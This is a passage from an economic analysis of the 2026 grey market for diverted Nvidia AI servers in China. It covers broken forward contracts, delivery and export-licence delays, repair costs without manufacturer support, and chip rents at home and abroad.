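A failure rate of 28% to 43% could be realistic for this trade. In the Keelung case, Taiwanese customs officers stopped 56 of the 130 servers (43%), though schemes that end in prosecution presumably lose a larger share of their goods than most.

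The real gap may also be smaller than 4.7 million yuan. The spot price is what sellers asked, while the forward price comes from a contract and may include a bulk discount. The two prices may also be for different configurations, since the contract was for a version labelled "3T", which may refer to its memory, and Caijing doesn't specify the configuration for the spot price. If such differences explain 1.5 million yuan of the gap, the chance of default in the last row falls from 28% to 20%.

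### Why sellers default

Under the September contract, a seller who delivered late owed 5% of the contract's total value. A seller who resold the servers to someone else owed 30% and had to refund everything the buyer had paid, with interest.

Zhou Zijie, the broker who spent two months in Shenzhen without completing a sale, explained to Caijing why a 30% penalty is too low. Suppose an owner sells a server forward for 7 million yuan, and the spot price is 13 million when it arrives. He gets 7 million if he delivers it, but keeps 10.9 million if he resells it and pays the 2.1 million penalty. Interest on the refund would reduce his 3.9 million gain only slightly. The penalty would have to be at least 86% to remove the incentive to break the contract.

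With a 30% penalty, reselling pays whenever the spot price is more than 1.3 times the contract price. For the September contract, that threshold is 13.4 million yuan. A seller who already had the servers could have gained 1.6 million yuan per server at September's spot price, 3.6 million at the 10 October price and 8.6 million at the late November price of 22 million.

The penalty applies to the whole contract, so a seller may have to pay it in full even if he resells only one server. On an order of eight, the penalty would be 24.7 million yuan, and at a spot price of 15 million yuan per server he would need to resell at least six to come out ahead. The clause therefore discourages a seller from reselling only a server or two, but once he breaks the contract, he has a strong incentive to resell the entire order.

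The penalty for late delivery may be easier to exploit. It is 515,000 yuan per server, and Caijing mentions no increase for longer delays. A seller could sell the first servers to a higher bidder and blame customs for the delay, and the buyer would have trouble checking. The seller would still owe the servers, so this works only if he can get replacements cheaply. For the buyer, the penalty would cover less than six weeks' rent at the November rate.

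These terms give the seller something close to an option, since he can deliver the server if prices stay low and resell it if they rise enough. Buyers are therefore most likely to lose their server when a replacement is most expensive.

Caijing warns that even a signed contract may be hard to enforce in court, because the goods came through channels that break the rules. Sellers who want repeat business still have a reason to deliver, but many who entered the trade in 2026 had no established business to protect.

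Zhou also claimed that the B300 servers previously in stock had all come from broken contracts. He had never sold one himself, so this is hearsay, but it would help explain why any servers were available immediately during a shortage. If he is right, a broken contract doesn't change the number of servers in China. One Chinese company gets its server sooner by outbidding another, which has to start again, and the seller keeps most of the price difference.

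### Large orders, blocked payments and fraud

According to Li, the minimum order for B300 servers through what he called regular channels is 128. At the September contract price, 128 servers would cost 1.3 billion yuan, or about $197 million. The Keelung order was almost the same size. Few of the new middlemen could finance such a purchase, and a company that wants one or two servers has to join a larger order or pay the spot price.

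The owner who would sell Zhou one server only with an order for eight more, to be delivered later, was also asking for a large commitment. At September's prices, the nine servers would have cost 97.4 million yuan, or 10.8 million each on average. If four of the eight later servers had never arrived and the buyer had lost the money paid for them, the five that did arrive would have cost 19.5 million each, well above the spot price for the first one.

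Paying the seller can also cause delays, as it did in the broker Zhang Yilin's deal for four AMD servers from Hong Kong. The customer paid Zhang and his partners in yuan, and they were supposed to pay the seller in dollars. Their company account was mostly idle except for occasional large payments, and the transfer would not go through. The limits on personal accounts were too low. A Chinese trading company eventually took over the payment, customs declaration and transport in return for a share of the profit, and Zhang and his partners earned nothing.

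In a worse case, Zhang's group was helping a company buy more than 8 million yuan of SK Hynix memory chips for later delivery. After they paid, an intermediary emptied the receiving account in Hong Kong and fled abroad. The buyer bore the loss because it had approved the transfer. Zhang showed Caijing his police report. Neither case involved B300 servers, but the same brokers also handle those servers and pay for them in similar ways.

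The Huaqiangbei vendors who quoted prices for B300 servers to the Washington Post's correspondent asked for a deposit before they would show the chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *美打擊晶片走私導致價格飆漲 輝達設備在中國喊價300萬美元*.

Buyers and sellers protect themselves with checks that slow the trade. Zhou's backer would not discuss a sale until customers proved they had the money. Large companies refused to provide proof because too many brokers had already wasted their time. The weeks spent finding a real seller are in addition to the delivery time in a contract.

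### How long buyers wait

Li described the route for a server ordered from one of Nvidia's main agents. Someone first switches it on in a third country, perhaps to make it look installed there. It then travels through Hong Kong or another transit point, and the importer declares its contents and origin to mainland customs. The authorities may seize it on the way.

| Route | Period | Time to delivery |
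|---|---|---|
| Lawful chips just below the American thresholds, in China | 2023 | over half a year |
| Diverted A100, H100 and B200 chips | 2023–2025 | no reliable figure |
| B300 servers under forward contracts | August 2026 | 8 to 12 weeks promised |
| B300 servers under forward contracts | September 2026 | 4 to 8 weeks promised |
| B300 servers from Chinese resellers | November 2026 | several weeks or longer |
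| H200 chips with American and Chinese approval | January to August 2026 | about 7 months |
| B300 servers for ordinary American customers | 2026 | no reliable figure |

Diversion may have saved buyers time between 2023 and 2025, so the gap in the record for those years matters. Vendors said in 2023 that small numbers of A100s were easy to get, and a distributor said in July 2025 that there was no shortage of B200s. Both statements suggest that deliveries could be quick, but neither gives a time in days or weeks. Buyers of diverted A100s in 2023 may have paid some of the premium to skip the long queue for lawful chips.

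By November 2026 the grey market had also become slow. Two resellers gave the South China Morning Post lead times of several weeks or longer, according to Freedom Bunker. A third reseller, in Shenzhen, said that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" through his channels, both to rent and to buy, and that the best he could offer was an H200, H100 or A100.

American customers probably waited less by then. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s came up for sale after the new American rule on remote access, and that some sellers outside China offered faster delivery. 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, reports that the American rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November, while rents in China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November. The extra delay for a Chinese buyer therefore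 probably grew in November, but it can't be calculated because nobody has published a typical delivery time for American customers.

Lawful buyers of the H200 waited longer than the delivery times promised in forward contracts for the B300. The Standard reported that in April both governments had approved the H200 exports but still disagreed about the conditions.

### Waiting for an American licence

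Exporters of controlled goods must wait for a licence before they can deliver them. In 2026, no licence would have allowed a B300 to be exported to China, but sales to countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam depended on one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average.

That average covers every kind of controlled good. For chips, Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to supply allies such as Canada and Japan. The smuggler promised to get a B300 to Shenzhen sooner, in 4 to 8 weeks, but a promised delivery time is not directly comparable with an average of actual waits.

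In surveys, exporters report much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed technology companies for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of the respondents, 58% reported average review times of over 180 days and 31% reported over 300, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) mentions applications pending for one to two years. In that survey, 56% of companies said comparable licences used to take one to three months.

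Both sets of figures could be right, because the official average includes only applications that BIS has finished processing. If BIS decided 80 applications in an average of 62 days and left 20 others undecided for a year, the average wait so far across all 100 would be 123 days. Companies with stuck applications may also be more likely to answer a survey, and exporters have an interest in pressing for faster licences.

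In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators blame the current leadership of BIS for the slowdown. They compare the 62 days with 38 days in 2023 and say the Department of Commerce has lost about 20% of its staff. But BIS puts the average for 2024 at 60 days, so almost all of the increase came before the change of administration in January 2025. The backlog of undecided applications could still have grown since then without affecting the average. BIS must decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days under an existing rule cited in a bill in the US Congress, but the senators cite reports that it was holding some indefinitely.

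### What a delay costs

Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every one to two years, so a buyer who needs the newest chips loses much of a server's useful life by waiting. In the formula for the cost of a usable server-hour, a wait of L years multiplies the cost by T / (T − L), where T is the number of years from the order until the server is obsolete. The table shows how much this adds to the cost of each hour.

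| Wait | Obsolete after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 8 weeks | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 13% | 5% |
| 6 months | 100% | 33% | 11% |

The first two columns suit a company that trains leading models and replaces its chips with each generation. They exaggerate the loss for most other companies, since a server stays useful after a better one comes out. Chinese companies were still paying for A100s in 2026, six years after Nvidia released them.

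A gradual decline in value is more realistic. CNAS estimated in 2023 that the performance a buyer gets per dollar doubles roughly every two years. If the value of an hour on a given chip halves over the same period, an eight-week delay reduces the server's lifetime value by about 5% and a twelve-week delay by about 8%. The 2026 shortage temporarily raised the price of old chips, so these figures may overstate buyers' losses that year.

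The formula also gives a second estimate of how much of the September price gap the wait explains. An eight-week delay on a server costing 10.3 million yuan is equivalent to paying an extra 1.9 million yuan (40% of the gap) if the server is obsolete after one year, 860,000 (18%) after two years and 330,000 (7%) after five. If avoiding the wait were the only reason to pay the spot price, it would make sense only for a buyer whose server would be obsolete within six months.

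Broken contracts make the average wait longer than the contract states. If each attempt takes eight weeks and 28% of contracts fail, a buyer who signs a new one after every failure waits eleven weeks on average. At a failure rate of 43%, the average is fourteen weeks, which adds 16% to the hourly cost of a server that is obsolete after two years. In a rising market, each new contract also costs more than the last. Between 8 September and late November, the spot price rose by about 7 million yuan, far more than the value of the computing time lost in those eleven weeks.

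## Repairs and updates without the manufacturer: the Shenzhen repair shops

The owner of a diverted server has to keep it running without help from Nvidia or the server maker. In 2025 one repair shop in Shenzhen charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan to fix a GPU, less than 1% of the price of an H100 server. Owners lose more money from GPUs that nobody can repair and from time spent waiting for repairs than they spend on repair fees. On plausible assumptions, losing support makes each working hour of an H100 server about 9% more expensive.

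### What lawful owners get

People in the trade told Reuters for a July 2025 investigation that Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years (BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*). But Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China.

A diverted chip may have lost its warranty before it reached China. Nvidia ends the warranty on the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, when the first owner transfers the machine to someone else. If its terms for data-centre chips are similar, the warranty ends when a shell company sells the server on. An American who bought a used server would also have no warranty, so export controls would not be the only cause of lost coverage.

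Users of diverted chips can still get the software they need most, because Nvidia offers it as free public downloads. These include the driver, which lets a computer's operating system control the GPU, and CUDA, the software that nearly all AI programs for Nvidia's chips run on. NCCL, Nvidia's library for moving data between GPUs, is also free. Nvidia lists all three in a paid support package too, but customers pay for the troubleshooting. The package covers server GPUs from the H100 to the GB300, except the versions that plug into an ordinary expansion slot, so owners of diverted cards of that type lose less support than owners of other diverted server GPUs.

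Firmware, the software stored in the hardware itself, is harder to get. Owners of DGX systems, Nvidia's complete servers, download it from the company's Enterprise Support Portal, according to the *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2*. The *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* describes a release, also supplied through the portal, that contains security updates for the GPUs. Without these updates, renting the server to strangers is riskier than using it on a closed network.

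But most of the diverted servers described so far came from Supermicro, Dell or Gigabyte, which build their own machines around Nvidia's GPU boards. Dell issues firmware for the H100 board as its own update package. Owners can find GPU firmware by searching Dell's support site for the chip's model name, according to Dell's *PowerEdge* instructions. A user in China may therefore be able to update such a server without contacting Nvidia. Firmware files can also be copied, so one lawful customer with an account could supply many other users.

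An exchange on Nvidia's developer forum shows the limits of free help. In *Where can I download the firmware for BlueField2 DPU controller?*, Shu asked about a network card that has its own processor. Someone replied with a link to a free bundle and advised Shu to take any remaining problem to Nvidia's support team, which would check what Shu was entitled to. The bundle lacked the firmware Shu needed.

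Nvidia's enterprise software is a separate product, licensed for a fixed term and generally not transferable. In 2024 the list price was $4,500 per GPU a year, or $36,000 a year for an eight-GPU server. Nvidia can't knowingly sell a licence for a diverted server, but the user saves the fee, and many AI developers use free programs such as PyTorch and vLLM instead.

| Item | Lawful owner | User of a diverted server |
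|---|---|---|
| Replacement of failed GPUs | Normally free for three years | Loses it |
| Drivers, CUDA and NCCL | Free download | Keeps them |
| Firmware for Nvidia's own servers | Support portal | Loses direct access |
| Firmware for other makers' servers | Maker's support site | May keep it |
| Enterprise software | Paid licence | Loses the licence and saves the fee |
| Engineers' help | Paid support | Loses it |

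Nvidia says paid support either comes with the hardware or can be bought from a server maker, an authorised reseller or Nvidia itself. A company with skilled engineers can replace much of this help on its own, but a small start-up will find that harder.

### The repair trade in Shenzhen

Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that around a dozen companies in China were repairing AI chips, mostly H100s but also A100s and others. One firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and began working on AI chips in late 2024. Demand was so strong that its owners set up a new company, which repaired up to 500 AI chips a month. Its advertising showed a room with space for 256 servers, where staff could test repaired chips under conditions like those in a customer's data centre.

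The second firm rented out GPUs until it switched to repairs in 2025. It could handle up to 200 chips a month and charged about 10% of a GPU's original selling price. That would be $2,500 to $3,750 per chip at the $25,000 to $37,500 listed for the 2024 H100 deals. The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800).

Repairing GPUs is legal in China, but the shop owners asked Reuters not to name them because they did not want attention from Chinese or American officials. Their figures are therefore hard to check, and a firm looking for customers has a reason to exaggerate its capacity.

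The shops test software, repair fans and circuit boards, diagnose and repair memory faults, and replace broken parts. Technicians can replace fans and voltage regulators because they are separate parts, but the GPU's processor and memory share one sealed package, joined by thousands of microscopic contacts. If the joints between the package and the board crack, a shop can solder the package back on, but it can't mend a broken processor.

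Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs can switch from a faulty row of memory to a spare one, so some memory faults need only a restart. If a whole memory stack fails, somebody has to open the chip package or replace it entirely. In its advertisement *Datacenter GPU Repair*, the Japanese company Ekoi offers to replace individual memory stacks on H100s and H200s in one to two weeks, with a 90-day warranty. This repair is very difficult outside a chip-packaging factory, so the claim needs better evidence than an advertisement.

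Shops also need parts that Nvidia won't sell them. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent Chinese repairers who salvage valuable chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs. A GPU with a ruined board can supply a working package for one with a ruined processor. Such repairs require a steady supply of dead GPUs of the right model, and few B300s are old enough to have failed.

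### How often GPUs fail

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the best-known public count of H100 failures. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faults in their memory caused another 72. The total of 220 is equal to 1.3% of the number of chips, or about 9% a year at that rate.

At a 9% annual failure rate, an eight-GPU server would have a GPU fail about once every 16 months. The chance of at least one failure in a given year is about one in two. The 9% rate is nearly twice the 5% that CNAS estimated for A100s.

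The 9% may be too high, because Meta counted interruptions rather than broken chips, and some of the GPUs probably worked again after a restart. But Meta's chips were fairly new and ran in a well-equipped data centre, while many chips in China are older and some are refurbished. Industry sources told Reuters that H100s and A100s there had been running around the clock for years and were failing more often. They said a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which implies a failure rate of 20% to 50% a year.

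The size of the repair trade provides a rough check on these rates. At full capacity, the two Shenzhen firms could repair 8,400 chips a year. That would cover the failures among more than 90,000 GPUs at a failure rate of 9%, but among only 17,000 to 42,000 at the rates the industry sources gave. If the other ten or so companies were as large as these two, the whole trade could handle about 50,000 repairs a year. At a 9% failure rate, running at full capacity would have required more than half a million GPUs in use, which seems too many for mid-2025. Either most of the other firms were much smaller or the chips in China failed more often than Meta's. Some of the repairs were to A100s that entered China lawfully, so the trade's size is a poor measure of diversion.

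### The yearly cost for an H100 server

Repairs cost little compared with the price of a server. If the shops could fix every failed GPU for 15,000 yuan, repairs would cost about 11,000 yuan per server each year at Meta's failure rate. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 complete machine 3.4 million, 5090 hundred units 455,000* lists an H100 server at 3.4 million yuan in September 2026, and another quotation that month was 3.21 million. At 3.3 million yuan per server, annual repairs would cost 0.3% of the price.

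Replacing a GPU that nobody can repair costs far more. A100 prices offer a way to estimate the price of a replacement H100. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 80G used complete system quoted at 1.16 million* lists a complete server at 1.16 million yuan and a set of eight A100s on their board at 870,000 yuan, or 75% of the server's price. The same share of an H100 server's price would be about 310,000 yuan per GPU. A buyer who needs only one GPU will probably pay more, so 350,000 yuan is a reasonable guess.

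An H100 server rented for an average of 82,500 yuan a month around Shanghai in late September 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*. At that rate, if a failure stops the whole of a similar server for two weeks, its owner loses about 38,000 yuan, more than twice the price of the repair.

The table starts from Meta's failure rate and assumes that a quarter of failed GPUs cannot be repaired. That share is a guess. Memory caused about a third of the GPU failures in Meta's count, and some memory faults are very hard to repair.

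| Change to the estimate | Yearly cost, yuan | Share of server price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99,000 | 3.0% |
| Shops can mend every GPU | 38,000 | 1.2% |
| Half of failed GPUs are beyond repair | 160,000 | 4.9% |
| Each failure stops the server for two months | 191,000 | 5.8% |
| 5% of GPUs fail per year | 55,000 | 1.7% |
| 20% of GPUs fail per year | 219,000 | 6.6% |
| 50% of GPUs fail per year | 547,000 | 17% |

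In the first row, replacement GPUs account for 64,000 yuan, idle time for 28,000 and repairs for 8,000. Doubling the shops' prices would add only 8,000 yuan to the total. This matters because the repair prices date from mid-2025, and the chips have become much more expensive since then.

Lawful owners also pay for repairs once the warranty ends. Suppose a lawful owner gets free replacements within three days for three years, then pays the same repair and replacement costs as the user of a diverted server. Over five years, with the same purchase price and the first-row assumptions, each working hour of the diverted server costs about 9% more than the lawful owner's. Higher spending on parts and repairs accounts for 6 percentage points of the difference, and longer stoppages for most of the rest. At a failure rate of 50% a year, the difference would be about 40%.

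Few market prices exist to compare with this estimate. In September 2026 a seller in southern China asked 3.25 million yuan for an H20 server with a three-year warranty, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium*. A new H20 server with less memory cost 2.4 million yuan. The 850,000 yuan difference also covers the extra memory and the brand, so it overstates the value of the warranty. Chinese sellers can evidently offer their own warranties, though the H20 was designed for lawful sale in China.

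For the B300, the cost of failures depends mostly on whether the shops can repair the GPUs. At the late November price of 22 million yuan per server, a replacement GPU would cost about 2 million yuan. If the shops could repair three out of four failed GPUs for 60,000 yuan each, failures would cost about 2.5% of the server's price a year, including two-week stoppages valued at the November rent. If they could repair none, the cost would rise to about 7%, which is still small compared with a premium of several hundred percent.

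Nvidia exaggerated the difficulty of running eight-GPU servers without its support when it told Reuters in July 2025 that using restricted products this way was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Chips in China had by then run for years, and customers were paying to keep them running. Nvidia also had an interest in making diversion look pointless, because Congress was considering bills that would require companies to track their chips.

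### Larger clusters

Training a large model uses many servers at once, and one failed GPU can stop the whole job until engineers remove its server and restart from the last saved state. In a cluster of 32 eight-GPU servers, an annual failure rate of 9% per GPU means a failure about every 16 days. Lawful owners and owners of diverted chips both face these failures, but they differ in how long a failed server stays out of use.

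If repairs take two weeks, an average of 0.9 servers out of 32 would be out of use. Failures sometimes come close together, so the owner might want two spare servers, which would add 6% to the purchase cost. If repairs take two months, about four servers would be out of use at any time. Keeping spare GPUs is cheaper than keeping spare servers, if the company's engineers can replace GPUs themselves.

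Large users can therefore manage without a warranty by buying extra hardware and hiring engineers. Shanghai Shuoyao, which acquired restricted Nvidia chips, advertised for engineers to work on H100s and H200s, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A company with one or two servers can't spread these costs across many machines.

### Racks with liquid cooling

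Nvidia made a narrower claim in April 2026, telling Reuters that diversion was bound to fail as systems became larger and more complex, and that it would provide no service or support for diverted systems. The GB300 NVL72 is a good test of this claim because it is a liquid-cooled rack about two metres tall that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms and holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. Jensen Huang once said such systems were too big to smuggle.

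If GB300 GPUs fail as often as Meta's H100s did, a rack has six or seven GPU failures a year, or one every eight weeks. The GPUs sit in 18 trays of four, which technicians can remove separately. If each failure puts one tray out of use for two weeks, the rack loses about 1.4% of its capacity on average. But if the owner needs all 72 GPUs for one model and has no spare tray, each failure stops the whole rack, leaving it idle for about a quarter of the year in total.

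The rack also contains more kinds of equipment that need matching software. For its own version of the earlier GB200 rack, Nvidia lists separate firmware files for the compute trays, network cards, switches and power supplies, all from one numbered release. An owner who updates one part with a file from the wrong release may create faults that are hard to trace, and a shop that repairs circuit boards can't necessarily fix them. Nvidia also warns that its own racks and the standard design use different firmware packages, so copying files from another customer is riskier for a rack than for an eight-GPU server.

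Liquid cooling makes physical repairs harder, but not impossible. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR780a V3 GPU 水迴路維修手冊*, a public repair manual for a liquid-cooled H100 or H200 server, calls for two people, a lift that can carry 181 kilograms, common screwdrivers, and special kits of heat-conducting pads for the metal plates that cool the chips. Someone without Lenovo's support can read the manual but still has to get the kits or find substitutes. Even for ordinary H100 and H200 servers, Lenovo's *The H100/H200 GPU Model components* reserves GPU board replacement for trained technicians.

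Nvidia's claim is thus more plausible for racks than for single servers. A lack of expert help could leave a rack idle for months, and a buyer with only one rack would have no backup. But a wealthy company could buy several racks and hire people who have worked on them elsewhere. Nobody has published how well a diverted rack runs, so the claim remains untested.

### The rack in Shanghai

At least one GB300 rack reached China. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged it as collateral for a bank loan. According to The Straits Times, Bloomberg took the rack's serial number from the loan documents in November 2026 and entered it in a public warranty database. The database listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, and gave a model name that matched a GB300 NVL72.

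The rack was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that the United States is investigating. Another company there, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server in documents for a 90 million yuan loan in 2025. It also listed 32 H200 servers but gave no serial numbers, which makes them harder to trace.

These documents show that lenders accepted banned hardware as collateral even though Nvidia won't repair it, but they don't show that the rack was running. The loan is therefore better evidence that racks can be smuggled despite their size than that they can work without Nvidia's support.

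Gigabyte at first declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. At a press conference on 30 November, three days after Bloomberg's report, it said it had traced the rack to a customer in Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte shipped the rack in late 2025 and believed it had later made small deliveries to the same customer. Gigabyte did not know how the rack had got to Shanghai.

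The rack, a sample unit, ended up in China even though the customer had signed an agreement not to divert it, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) adds that Gigabyte said it had obtained US permission for the export. If so, the US government had probably seen the declared buyer's name too.

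### Whether asking for support exposes the owner

Shanghai Shuoyao was exposed by a serial number in its loan documents, which Gigabyte compared with its sales records within three days. A manufacturer could make the same check after a request for support, because an owner who wants a replacement part normally has to give a serial number and a delivery address. If the manufacturer sold the server to a company in Malaysia and the request comes from Shanghai, it has good evidence of diversion.

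If a user contacts the manufacturer, the middleman has more to lose than the user. The user has generally broken no Chinese law, although the American government can blacklist the user's company. The middleman may lose his supplier. Gigabyte, for example, said it would stop deliveries to a Malaysian customer if it confirmed a breach. A middleman who plans more orders therefore has good reason to forbid customers to contact the manufacturer.

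A middleman might instead make the warranty claim in the name of the company that first bought the server. The failed GPU would have to travel back from China, which takes time and gives customs officers another chance to find it. A support engineer might also ask for the server's records or offer to visit. Published cases don't show how often middlemen make such claims. A local repair for 20,000 yuan avoids the delay and the risk of discovery, so it makes sense even for someone who could get a free replacement.

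Nvidia could make false claims harder by requiring proof of a server's location before it provides support. Its Fleet Intelligence tracking software could supply that proof. Leiphone's *黄仁勋归期悬而未决，买GPU的人已经不敢下单* reports that Nvidia had begun requiring some Southeast Asian customers to use the software as a condition of becoming its cloud partners. There is no evidence that Nvidia also requires it for repairs or updates. In November 2026 some members of Congress were trying to attach a bill on checking chip locations to the annual defence act.

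Making support conditional on the software would have little effect on a user in China, who already does without support. It would be a bigger problem for a front company that makes warranty claims for servers it has already sent on.

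## Renting chips abroad, and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that needed computing power could rent chips in places such as Malaysia and Singapore instead of bringing them into China, and the industry generally treated this as legal. Rents are therefore a second measure of what the controls cost. In April 2026 a B300 server sold for about 87% more in China than in the United States, but renting one in China cost about the same as renting one abroad, or less. By November Chinese rents seem to have overtaken foreign ones. After the United States restricted offshore renting, Chinese rents kept rising while rents elsewhere fell.

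### How offshore renting limits the price of a diverted server

A company may be able to use either a diverted server in Shenzhen or a rented one in Malaysia. If so, the most it will pay for the diverted server is the rent it would save, plus whatever having the machine in China is worth to it, minus the cost of electricity, staff and repairs, which rent normally covers.

The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives B300 rents from an index run by Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. Renting one chip cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 on 24 November. The table divides the Chinese purchase price of a B300 server by the monthly rent for eight chips at these rates. The April rate is an estimate that assumes rents rose steadily over the year.

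| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Rent abroad per chip-hour | Months of rent the price would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $567,000 | $4.55 | 21 |
| April 2026 | $1.03 million | about $6 | 29 |
| October 2026 | $2.54 million | $7.72 | 56 |
| Late November 2026 | $3.28 million | $7.19 | 78 |

In late 2025, buying a server, even from a smuggler, cost less than renting one abroad for a company that needed it for well over two years, so foreign rents did little to hold down the smuggled price. By October 2026, a buyer had to use the server for almost five years before buying cost less than renting, and longer if rents fell, as they normally do when a chip ages. A company that was free to rent abroad therefore had little reason to buy at that price.

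The remaining buyers probably either couldn't rent abroad, for example because Chinese law restricts sending some data out of the country, or expected to lose the option. Nvidia was already limiting such rentals. Downing reported on 9 November that its cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers.

Offshore renting also reduced the number of companies bidding for diverted servers. Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented AI computing. According to the website Freedom Bunker, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI work linked to China used 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts there, or 15% to 25% of demand for data centres of all kinds. The site's profit calculation implies that this is equivalent to about 270,000 to 390,000 B300s. If even a small part of that demand had moved to the grey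 market, it would have pushed up prices there.

### Why companies thought renting was legal

American export rules apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. A company that rents chips over a network receives only the results of its calculations. BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside the rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

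The October 2023 rule required a licence to send chips to another country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it was unclear whether this included chips that a Malaysian company bought to serve Chinese customers, as National Law Review (2026) explains. BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access, which suggested that it didn't already have that authority. Congress never passed the bill.

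In November 2026 BIS announced a broader reading of the 2023 rule. It said the rule had always required a licence if a Chinese company was the direct or indirect buyer of the chips, or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advised companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". If BIS is right, an operator that built a data centre for a single Chinese tenant in 2024 may have needed a licence for the chips, while one that rented a third of its capacity to Chinese companies probably did not.

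### Cheap rents in 2024

The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that small Chinese cloud providers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while small American providers charged about $10. The Chinese price, about $0.75 per chip-hour, was about 40% lower than the American price of about $1.25.

This is evidence against the controls having a large effect at the time. Most users want computing power rather than chips, so a premium on servers matters to them only if it raises rents. If A100s had been scarce in China, companies would have bid rents there above American levels.

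But A100 rents are a poor measure of the cost of diversion, because many A100s, and the nearly identical A800s, had arrived in China lawfully. Once an owner has paid for a server, any rent above the running costs is better than leaving it idle. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that many of the data centres China built during the AI boom were unused. Owners of empty data centres compete by cutting rents, even if replacing their chips would be expensive.

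The low rents also came from small providers, whose service may have been less reliable. Large Chinese cloud companies charged at least twice as much.

In the same year, brokers were selling diverted H100s at premiums of perhaps 50% to 65%. Low rents and high premiums could coexist if the country had plenty of older chips and too few new ones. In that case, the controls had little effect on the cost of ordinary AI computing in 2024 but made large clusters of the newest chips more expensive to build. Low rents would eventually have discouraged people from buying more servers to rent out, but by 2026 demand had absorbed much of the surplus.

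### Rents for the B300 in 2026

Chip rents in China had been lower than American rents, but by June 2026 they were in many cases as high or higher, according to Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden*, a Swedish account of the Financial Times' reporting.

The highest April rent The Standard reported for eight B300 chips was 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. That is 32.5 yuan, or $4.78, per chip-hour, assuming 730 hours in a month. Liquid Compute's index was between $4.55 and $7.72 at the time, so the Chinese rent was at most 5% above the foreign one, and about 20% below it if the index stood at $6. Contract length may explain some of the difference, since renting for a full year usually costs less per hour.

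So the server cost 87% more to buy in China but no more to rent, perhaps partly because landlords had bought their servers before the price rose. At a rent of 190,000 yuan a month, a server bought for 4 million yuan in late 2025 earns back its price in 21 months, but one bought for 7 million takes 37. Landlords also competed with data centres abroad, where tenants could move if the rent rose too far. Offshore renting seems to have protected Chinese users from much of the rise in server prices that spring.

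The 400,000 yuan a month that an investment blog reported in November works out to $10.22 per chip-hour. That is 32% above Liquid Compute's rate for the end of October and 42% above its rate for 24 November. But the Chinese rent isn't high compared with SpaceX's. Freedom Bunker mentions that SpaceX had reportedly been charging $15 to $15.50 per chip-hour for small clusters of B200s and B300s at short notice, and then cut this to $10 to $12.

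One deal suggests much higher rents in China, if it was genuine. Stan reports that, according to the disputed documents, Moonshot agreed in August to pay 432 million yuan to rent 32 B300 servers in the city of Qingyang. That is about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350% more than the going American rate. By that estimate, the same rental would cost about $450,000 per server in the United States, enough to rent a server for ten to twelve months at $6.50 to $7.72 per chip-hour.

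If the contract was for one year, Moonshot agreed to pay 1.1 million yuan a month per server, almost three times the rent the blog reported in November. If it was for three years, the rent was 375,000 yuan a month, which fits the blog's figure but is only about 38% more than an American rent of $7 per chip-hour. The servers' owner used the contract as security for a 200 million yuan bank loan, so it had a reason to show the bank a large contract. Moonshot denies doing any business with the owner.

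### What the November rule requires

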